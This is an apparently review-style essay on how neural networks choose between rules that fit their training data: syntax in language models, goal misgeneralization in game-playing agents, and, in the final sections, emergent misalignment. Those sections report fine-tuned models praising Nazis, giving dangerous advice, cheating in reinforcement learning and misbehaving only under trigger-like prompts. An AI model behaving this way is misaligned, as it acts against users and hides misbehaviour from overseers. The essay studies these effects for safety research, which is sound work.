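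The researchers had to give the network the correct tree for every sentence, including the question it had to produce. The question's tree may have given away part of the answer, because it has a place for an auxiliary inside the relative clause ("that don't dance"). A network that used the tree only for the input scored just 13%. The present-tense task doesn't have this problem, because "swims" and "swim" fit the same tree, so the tree network's 94% on that task is more convincing.

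Networks that have to find the structure themselves have had less success. McCoy and colleagues tried an LSTM designed to form its own trees, and it scored 5% on both tasks. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) gave transformers a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. That suits nested phrases, because the phrase that began last has to end first. The best version, which can track several possible parses at once, got the whole question right 32% of the time, compared with about 0% for most earlier networks. But on a version of the present-tense task, it still tended to make the verb agree with the nearest noun.

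Recurrent networks with the same stacks failed even on ordinary test sentences. DuSell and Cotterell think this is because a hidden state of fixed size cannot hold enough of the input to copy it accurately. There seem to be no published results on this test for state-space models, a newer family of networks that also compress the text into a running state.

### Predicting every word

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers trained from scratch also strongly preferred word order, and attributed their success with real grammar to their huge training sets. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found that much depends on the training objective. Suppose the statement and the question together form a sequence of *n* words. A language model learns to predict every word from the ones before it, which means minimising

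loss = −Σ log *p*(word *i* | words 1 to *i* − 1), for *i* = 1 to *n*

Earlier studies of question formation had used an objective that covers only the output, which is the question. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five grammatical tasks, and only language modelling led transformers to generalise by structure on all of them. Its score on question formation averaged about 75% over five seeds. The networks got ordinary test sentences right long before they adopted the structure rule, so a short training run could have ended before the change.

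The comparison also included the same kind of transformer trained with an objective that counted only errors on the output. That objective usually lowered the score, although three of five 12-layer networks still reached 100%.

A GRU trained as a language model also adopted the structure rule for questions, while a GRU trained only on the output did not. This weakens the earlier conclusion that a network needs a parse tree to generalise by structure. The GRU's architecture allowed the structure rule, but training only on the output did not favour it. Ahuja and colleagues did not repeat the GRU experiment on the present-tense task, where the tree network's advantage had been most convincing.

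Their explanation relies on simplicity bias. The word-order rule is simpler if all one has to do is pick an auxiliary, but a model of whole sentences also has to account for the relative clauses and for the agreement between subjects and verbs. To compare the two, the researchers wrote one grammar based on phrases and another based on word order, and scored each by

log prior + log likelihood

The prior is lower for grammars with more rules, and the likelihood measures how well a grammar predicts the sentences. On a varied set with 120 types of sentence, the log prior and log likelihood summed to −367 − 639 = −1,006 for the phrase grammar and −619 − 616 = −1,235 for the word-order grammar, so the phrase grammar scored better. A transformer trained on these sentences generalised by structure. On a set with only 12 types, a crude grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other scored best,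 and the transformer showed no clear preference. The match between the grammar scores and the transformer's behaviour is suggestive, but it rests on two datasets and a handful of grammars.

A network can also contain both the structure rule and the word-order rule. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained transformer that scored 30% and switched off some of its attention heads, the units that move information between words, without changing any weights. Switching off one set of heads left a network that scored 100%, and switching off a different set left one that scored 0%. The researchers could still find both of these smaller networks late in training. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the structure rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find one that followed word order.

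### Sentences that favour structure

With the architecture and objective fixed, the choice of rule depends on the statements in the training data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept all the ambiguous questions and varied only the statements that the model had to copy. In some, a relative clause separated the subject from its verb (center embedding), as in "The zebras that don't dance do chuckle." In others, the clause came at the end, as in "The zebras do see the yak that doesn't dance."

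The researchers trained transformers with 50 random seeds on each mixture. Without center-embedded statements, none of the 50 learned the structure rule. When all the copied statements were center-embedded, the models strongly favoured that rule. In such statements, word order is a poor guide to which verb goes with which subject, so a language model that has to predict the verbs benefits from tracking structure. It evidently then uses structure to form questions too, even though the statements do not show how to form them.

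These statements are not sufficient by themselves. McCoy and colleagues also included them, and most of their recurrent networks still followed word order. The training objective and the network also had to be suited to learning sentence structure from these statements.

Mixing the two kinds of statement made training unstable. Every model scored perfectly on ordinary test sentences, but in some runs the held-out score kept swinging until the end of training. The runs that settled scored near 100% or near 0%, and with some mixtures the outcome depended on the seed. An average over seeds can therefore be misleading, since a mean of 50% may come from two groups of networks that follow opposite rules.

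The variety of sentence structures in the training data also mattered. The researchers kept the number of center-embedded statements at 50,000 but changed how many sentence structures appeared among them. With fewer than five structures, the models applied the structure rule only to structures they had seen. Between about five and 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the general rule.

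### How much text changes the preference

Developers first pretrain practical language models on large amounts of general text, then fine-tune them for a task. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested how pretraining affects the choice between linguistic and surface features. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, on 1 million to 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which had trained on about 30 billion.

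They then fine-tuned each model on 20 ambiguous tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every sentence in the positive class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the other class had neither. The test sentences had only one of the two features. To measure the strength of each preference, they also replaced up to 1% of the fine-tuning examples with sentences that fit only the linguistic feature.

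| Words of pretraining | Share of such examples at which linguistic features began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | no full switch even at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | already partly switched at 0% |

Only the public model often chose linguistic features without any such help, and even it frequently used surface features. The preference also varied by feature, with most models ignoring sentence length but relying heavily on whether a sentence was in title case.

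Most of the smaller models could already detect the linguistic features. Nearly all of them learned a feature when it alone predicted the label, though those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble with two of the four linguistic features. Like networks that encode shape but classify by texture, the models did not necessarily use the features they could detect. Extra pretraining mostly changed which feature they used.

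The amount of text is probably not the only cause of the final step. Unlike the others, the public model also trained on news and web pages, and the models trained on little text were smaller to prevent overfitting. There was only one public model, so its result may partly reflect its random seed.

### Depth and the kind of text

In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) varied both architecture and pretraining text. They first fine-tuned published transformers, all pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text, on ambiguous questions. Adding layers improved accuracy on the held-out questions roughly three to five times as much as using the same number of extra parameters to make the layers wider.

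They then pretrained their own models on 5 million words of speech to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia, and fine-tuned them in the same way. Part of this experiment has a crossed design. The table gives the share of held-out questions that began with the correct auxiliary.

| Layers in each half of the network | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
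| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

Increasing depth from 2 to 16 layers added 21 points for models trained on speech to children and 40 points for those trained on Wikipedia. Training on speech to children instead of Wikipedia added 41 points at 2 layers and 22 at 16, so simpler text made up for much of the disadvantage of a shallow network. Each model was pretrained only once, however, so small differences between models mean little.

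In these smaller models, depth was not clearly more important than width. With eight layers and Wikipedia text, the narrowest network scored 7%, a medium one 46% and the widest 26%.

To score well above 50%, the models needed five million words of speech to children, 100 million words of web text or simplified Wikipedia, or a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. But adding the speech to 100 million words of web text or Wikipedia did not help. Mueller and Linzen suggest that the styles may be too different to learn together, and that training on the simpler text first might work better.

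The advantage of simple text may not extend beyond this procedure. Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 10 to 100 million words and, without fine-tuning, checked whether they gave a correct question a higher probability than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%. Transformers trained on a mixture of speech to children, subtitles, stories and other simple text scored 52–56%, and those trained on Wikipedia scored 59–61%. These results, from the paper's own table, contradict its statement that the child-oriented text worked better for questions.

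Their comparison of architectures produced no consistent winner either. After training on 50 million words of child-oriented text without the sentences that directly settle these rules, LSTMs scored lower than transformers on question formation (46% against 54%) but higher on rules about which parts of a sentence a question word can refer to (83% against 72%). Building in a preference for nested structure or for recent words improved grammar in general but did not consistently help with the rules in the test.

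### Pretraining as an acquired prior

Pretraining leaves a model with preferences that affect what it learns next, much as its architecture does. One can call this an acquired prior. For an idealised learner that chooses between the two rules by probability, the effect of new examples is

odds after fine-tuning = odds before fine-tuning × *P*(new examples | structure rule) ÷ *P*(new examples | word-order rule)

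where the odds are the probability of the structure rule divided by that of the word-order rule. Ambiguous examples are equally probable under both rules, so they leave the odds unchanged. The earlier preference then decides the outcome, whether it came from the architecture or from past data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unambiguous example multiplies the odds by 10. A model that starts at 1 to 1,000 against the structure rule needs three such examples to reach even odds, and one that starts at 1 to 10 needs only one. Real networks do not follow this formula exactly, but it matches the pattern in RoBERTa, where models with more pretraining needed fewer corrective examples.

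Mueller and Linzen treat pretraining as part of the learner's inductive bias. This makes sense for someone who fine-tunes an existing model and cannot change how it was pretrained, but for the developer who chose the pretraining text, pretraining counts as data.

An acquired prior can override many differences between architectures. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks to find starting weights from which it learns new tasks quickly. This instils a prior more directly than ordinary pretraining does. In one experiment, the networks had to learn a concept such as "red and square" from ten pictures.

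| Network | Random starting weights | Meta-learned starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 77.5% | 93.5% |
| Convolutional | 84.2% | 93.7% |
| LSTM | 81.8% | 94.6% |
| Transformer | 80.7% | 94.3% |

The gap between the best and worst architecture shrank from 6.7 points to 1.1, though some of this narrowing may be because all the scores were closer to 100%. The architectures still differed on harder tasks, and those that did well starting from random weights also tended to benefit more from meta-learning. All four architectures failed badly on tasks far from those they had practised.

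A learned prior is stored in weights that later training can change, unlike a fixed filter or a tree network's wiring. Fine-tuning can therefore alter a model's behavior as well as its grammar.

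## Which goal a game-playing agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a reward for certain outcomes, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Reward serves the same purpose as a classifier's labels, so it doesn't distinguish between two goals that earn the same reward in every training level, just as labels don't distinguish between two rules that both fit them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate agents learning the wrong goal in this situation.

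By their definition, an agent trained on a reward *R* misgeneralizes its goal if, in new conditions, it still acts capably but earns little of *R* because it appears to pursue a different reward, *R′*. When a classifier mislabels a cow on a beach, it is hard to tell whether the classifier lacks an ability or uses the wrong feature, but with an agent, one can judge how well it gets around separately from where it goes. An agent that loses its skills gets stuck or crashes, while one that keeps them can take a long series of actions towards an outcome nobody intended.

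Langosco and colleagues compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if it were following fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The researchers scripted these paths instead of training agents to produce them, and the method requires a list of every possible goal. In larger games, they inferred the goal from behaviour.

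### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The training levels varied a great deal, but none of them separated the coin from the end of the level.

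The team then trained further agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. When just 2% of training levels had a random coin, the agents missed it far less often in the test, and larger shares reduced the misses further. This is the clearest evidence that training data can steer an agent's goal, because the network and the reward stayed the same. But the two goals no longer earned the same reward, since running to the end sometimes earned nothing. The experiment therefore shows how little data it takes to correct the preference, but not why the agent preferred the end of the level when both goals worked equally well.

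The corrective levels do not have to cover every coin position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, and the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

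An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right collected 55.50%. Their own method, a company's proprietary algorithm, used unlabelled images from the new levels to produce two candidate rewards, and a single human choice between them was enough to identify the intended goal. The resulting agent collected 71.70% of the coins, but the comparison with the standard agent is uneven because the new agent had also practised on the new kind of level.

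"Run to the end" is ambiguous, because the agent could be moving right or seeking the wall beside the coin. The network's shared convolutional layers feed two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor kept going through it all 114 times it got there. The two outputs had learned different shortcuts from the same levels. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases, and the two outputs also have different training objectives.

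An agent can also have more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of the cheese-seeking networks and found several goals that depended on the context. In some mazes, the network ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

### Yellow gems and red lines

In another version of the maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random position, so the agent could not rely on location. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

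Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found problems with this test. The game shrinks each picture from 512×512 pixels to 64×64 before the agent receives it. This made the line vanish about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze, with 5×5 squares, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that were always visible at the agent's resolution. Training took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

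Researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original test, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose the line and others the gem. Many of the same agents had apparently switched from a colour preference to a shape preference.

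The explanation lies in how the agent receives colour, which is as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either of those channels. The table shows what an agent should choose if it uses only one of them.

| Channel used | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red line | Yellow gem |
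| Green | Yellow gem | Green line |

In the green channel, a red line is invisible and a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training. The same agent would therefore seem to go by colour when tested with a red line and by shape when tested with a green one. On the original textured backgrounds, more agents chose the gem over the red line than over the green one, perhaps because the textures contain the three colours unevenly. On black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

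To test the explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured whether each of 100 agents preferred a green line to a red one, and used this to predict how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The regression accounted for 56% of the variation between agents (*R*² = 0.56), so the choice of channel explains much of the apparent colour preference, but not all of it. One result fits the explanation badly. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background could detect it only in the red channel, so the researchers expected no misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, which the researchers could not explain.

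They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and gave each agent 11 tests. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Searching that many results will turn up something unusual, but each agent faced 1,000 levels per test, so chance within a test is unlikely to explain such large differences.

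### How many runs an attribution needs

These agents all had the same architecture and the same kind of training levels, yet they could prefer opposite objects. Suppose each run is equally likely to settle on the red or the green channel, whatever the architecture. A researcher who trains one convolutional agent and one transformer will then find opposite preferences half the time, and may wrongly attribute the difference to architecture. With three runs of each, the chance that all the convolutional agents prefer one channel and all the transformers prefer the other is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Rare behaviour is much harder to rule out, because a behaviour that occurs in one run in 512 has only a 2% chance of appearing in ten runs.

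The same risk applies to claims about data, especially when there is only one run per dataset. Agreement between seeds can also mislead. Langosco and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across several seeds, but a test with a green line would have been more likely to reveal differences between the agents.

Newer work has the same difficulty. *Why2Speak* (2026) used three runs for each of two reward objectives, and the results varied more between runs than between objectives. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) examined a single Minecraft agent and compares this situation to a biology lab with one rat.

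### Colour and shape in other agents

Hill, Clark and colleagues kept an agent's network fixed and varied the words it learned (*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, 2017). The agent moved around a simulated room and had to bump into the object that matched a word. Some words could refer to either a color or a shape. "Dax", for instance, always went with a black pencil. The researchers then asked the agent for a "dax" and offered it a blue pencil and a black fork.

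An agent that had learned eight colour words and no shape words chose by colour, and one that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words chose by shape. Hill and colleagues conclude that the data probably matter more than the convolutional architecture. But an agent that had learned eight words of each kind also chose by colour. They suggest that colour was easier to use because the red, green and blue inputs give it directly.

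Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference: shape generally influenced their agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 convolutional agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. One possible reason for the result is that each object had a 16×16-pixel square, while objects in the original maze could shrink to between one and four pixels, leaving little shape to detect. The networks also differed, so the two studies cannot show which difference mattered. Brown and Young used one seed per agent, though their averages cover many agents.

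Most of the agents trained on two goals in succession, and the first goal still influenced their preferences after they trained on the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied more on that feature and learned less about the new one. For example, agents trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than agents trained only on a red cross. An agent's earlier training can thus act as an acquired prior, as pretraining does in a language model.

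### Choosing levels by regret

The random coins worked because the researchers already knew what the agent had confused with the goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a way to find useful levels without knowing this. It relies on regret:

regret in a level = best possible expected score − the agent's expected score

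Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the shortcut goal and the intended goal conflict in a share α of the levels, and training may end within ε of the best possible average. An agent that pursues the shortcut loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each conflicting level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with this agent. For example, if the goals conflict in 1% of levels and ε is 2%, training can end with an agent that always follows the shortcut.

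This theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible, not that it will happen. Whether a network learns the shortcut depends on its inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result for two goals that never conflict in training.

Minimax-regret training instead minimises regret in the mixture of levels where it is highest. An adversary, which is a program that selects levels, looks for those where the agent falls furthest short. An agent that ignores the cheese will get more levels with the cheese away from the corner. If the agent can observe the whole level, an ideal agent has no regret anywhere, so one within ε of the ideal satisfies

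regret on any mixture of levels ≤ regret on the worst mixture ≤ ε

It follows that such an agent scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of these levels, however rare the conflicts were in the original training set. This second theorem holds whichever goal the network prefers, provided that training reaches this point, the adversary can produce conflicting levels, and the reward is correct in them.

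The team tested the idea in three small grid games, varying the share of conflicting levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The table shows roughly what share of conflicting levels ordinary training needed to produce the intended behaviour.

| Game | Shortcut goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | 1% |
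| Keys and chests | Collect too many keys | 10% |

The 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold. With regret-based selection, 1% was enough in the corner game for every version tested, and some versions needed less. The simpler method stored levels with high estimated regret and replayed them, while a more advanced one, ACCEL, also made small edits to them. When ACCEL had the exact best score for each level, it worked in all three games even at 0.001%.

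The best possible score is usually unknown, so the practical versions used the highest score the agent had ever reached in a level. That score can be far too low if the agent has never played the level well. This estimate clearly failed in the game of keys and chests, where the agent earns reward only for opening chests. The conflicting levels had ten keys and only three chests, so an agent was unlikely to reach a high score by chance. The method underestimated the agent's regret there, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

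Rare conflicts were also a problem because the adversary had to find them first. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a conflicting one, so none of the methods could help when 0% of the original levels had conflicts. In a further test, edits that could create conflicts prevented misgeneralization even at 0%.

### Changing the agent's network

Langosco and colleagues, Ramanauskas and Şimşek, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues all used versions of the convolutional network from an earlier agent called IMPALA. Their experiments therefore show much more about levels and seeds than about architecture.

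Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing architectures in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They took agents trained on the same Atari games and tested them on altered versions, most of which were easier for people. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle's position in place of the ball's. Earlier work had found this shortcut both in neural networks that receive pixels and in agents that follow explicit rules about objects.

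IMPALA kept a higher score on the altered games than the other pixel-based agents, which all used the same simpler convolutional architecture. Blüml and colleagues infer that architecture matters more than the learning algorithm. But IMPALA differs from the others in both architecture and learning algorithm. It still lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games.

The comparison of agents that receive a list of objects with one that receives pixels is better controlled, because all of these agents used the same learning algorithm. Colour changes hardly affected the object-based agents, and one type, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% of its performance on 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to the gameplay still caused large losses. Extracting objects before learning starts can remove colour as a shortcut, but it leaves the opponent's paddle available as one. However, these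 tests measure lost performance, and we cannot tell from a low score whether the agent pursued another goal or lost its skill.

A similar doubt applies to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which trained a decision tree on a game where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree got stuck when the goal or the surrounding lava moved. The study calls this goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck looks more like a loss of capability by Langosco and colleagues' definition.

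Vision transformers have had even less attention. Tao, Reda and van de Panne (2022), in *Evaluating Vision Transformer Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, compared them with convolutional networks on control tasks. The convolutional networks generally performed better, but the study did not test which goals the agents had learned. Nobody seems to have trained both kinds of network on the same ambiguous levels with enough seeds to compare their goals, so it is unknown whether a transformer would also run past the coin, or whether placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels would correct it as easily.

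## Fine-tuning data and what language models generalize from it

Fine-tuning examples can fit more than one trait, just as an agent that always finds the coin at the end of the level can learn either to get the coin or to reach the end. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The examples fit both a narrow trait, writing insecure code, and a much broader one, acting against the user. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked about things unrelated to programming. The team called this emergent misalignment.

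The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of about 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions that they had chosen in advance.

### Changing the request but keeping the answer

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original study's two controls. One kept the programming requests but replaced the insecure code with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned.

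The second control is more informative because the model learned to produce exactly the same code, so the code alone cannot explain the broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code implies bad intentions when nobody asked for it, but not when a teacher requested it.

However, the change of context may have hidden the effect instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the teaching version with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. Its misalignment rate was near zero on the usual questions but rose to 7.1% when they wrapped each question in a note about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. The rate reached only 0.3% in GPT-4o, so this result depends on the model.

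Fine-tuning can also cause misalignment when the data doesn't imply malice. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that harmless answers expressing odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, produce some misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted ones caused some.

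Superficial properties of the data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

It is still unsettled why a model learns the broad trait when the narrow one fits the examples. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who found the broad solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. If so, the broad trait is more available to the model, much as colour is more available than shape to many image networks. Zhang and colleagues also tried several learning-rate schedules, but none gave clearly better behaviour for the same training loss.

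### The same data in different models

Turner, Soligo and colleagues soon reproduced emergent misalignment in smaller open models, using data such as risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. These replications let researchers hold the data fixed and test how much the effect depends on the model.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models from four families on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds each. The insecure code made only two models significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three more with one seed. Larger models were more affected (r = 0.67, including GPT-4o), but models with more than 200 billion parameters account for most of that correlation. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned. Some of that is unsurprising, since questions about harm and safety are close to the subject of the training data.

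The largest crossed design so far is in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets. The study measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. For each kind it computed

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. The table gives the average shift over all behaviours and datasets.

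| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |

The models ranked similarly in susceptibility across datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.80, so susceptibility seems to be a fairly stable property of a model. Model size did not predict susceptibility. This need not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because none of these models comes near 200 billion parameters.

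Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on control datasets, nearly all of which paired the same requests with good answers. The average shift was −0.023 for the control data, compared with 0.233 for the harmful data. With one exception, no model rose above 0.090 on any control dataset. The large differences between models therefore appear only when the data are harmful, and even harmful data have almost no effect on one model. As with an amplified shortcut in a ReLU network, the effect is an interaction between the data and the model.

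Nearly all of these models are transformers, so differences between them should not be read as differences between architectures. The models also differ in their pretraining text and in how developers later trained them to be helpful and safe, and most developers don't publish enough to separate these influences. Schreiber and Goldstein's study includes one comparison that holds the architecture fixed, between the finished version of DeepSeek-V3.1 and a base version without the later training. On a ten-point alignment scale, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the finished version's score by 3.7 points more than fine-tuning on secure code did, and the base version's by 1.8 points more. Training before the fine-tuning can evidently double the effect without any change in architecture, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the study used two seeds per version.

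Qwen3.8, the only model in the table with a clearly different architecture, barely changed. In 48 of its 64 layers, a state-space component replaces attention. The architecture could explain the small change, but a simpler possibility is that fine-tuning had less influence on this model than on the others. The researchers fine-tuned every model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to some of them. In Qwen3.8, they made no additions to the state-space components. Gemma-4 also changed little, although this explanation does not apply to it.

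Domingues and colleagues also used one seed for each combination, and Schreiber and Goldstein's findings suggest that a second seed can change the conclusion about a model. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so its high score may partly reflect worse answers in general.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations, the internal values that a network computes, for each test question before fine-tuning. These predicted 20–50% of the variation in how harmless the answers were afterwards. But the same model misbehaved on different questions after fine-tuning on different datasets, so the model's state before fine-tuning did not by itself determine which questions it would misbehave on.

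The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned of the task. When models were fine-tuned on medical advice, stopping early never achieved this.

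### Inoculation prompting

If a model draws a bad conclusion from its training examples because nothing else explains them, one remedy is to supply another explanation. In inoculation prompting, developers train the model on the examples with an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, then omit the instruction when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tried this on school mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

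This is probably because training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. Suppose the model answers in Spanish with probability *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is an internal score. The loss for a Spanish example is −log *p*, and training pushes *z* up in proportion to 1 − *p*. In a made-up example where the instruction raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.98, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.02. The instruction doesn't make capital letters any more likely, so the model still learns to use them.

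One instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset. An instruction of similar length and style that did not mention flawed code had no such effect. In another test, an instruction that relied on an invented fact worked only after the model had learned the fact. Both results support the explanation that an instruction works only if it makes the trait expected.

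Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the same idea with training that rewarded playful, brief answers. Asking for brevity during training left the model almost as playful as before, but with almost none of the brevity. They also found that if an instruction is so strong that it produces more of a trait than the training rewards, training reduces the trait.

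Anthropic has used the method on a much larger scale. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that it cut by 75–90% the misalignment that resulted from cheating in the company's reinforcement learning.

### What inoculation and harmless data leave behind

Training with an inoculation prompt can teach a model to behave badly only when it is given a similar prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The trained model behaved well without an instruction but gave misaligned answers when told to be a "maximally truth-seeking AI". That instruction had no such effect on the original model.

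Another experiment mixed 90 innocuous answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. A model trained on this data without an inoculation instruction identified itself as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the format of the 90 answers. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated the behaviour in nine of ten models. When those nine were given the same instruction in testing, the rate rose to close to 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the behaviour back in a substantial share of answers.

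Training a model on its own answers, which is closer to how Anthropic used inoculation prompting, reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them. In one test, repeating the inoculation prompt after this training produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers.

Diluting the bad data has a similar weakness. GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on standard questions even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code and only 10% were harmless conversations. But when asked to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. With 20% insecure code, the figure was still 22%. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code worked better, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.41%.

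In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels largely corrected the agents. The difference is probably due to the kind of examples added. A coin away from the end of the level directly contradicts the wrong goal. Harmless conversations are consistent with the rule "behave badly when the request looks like code", so adding thousands of them leaves that rule intact.

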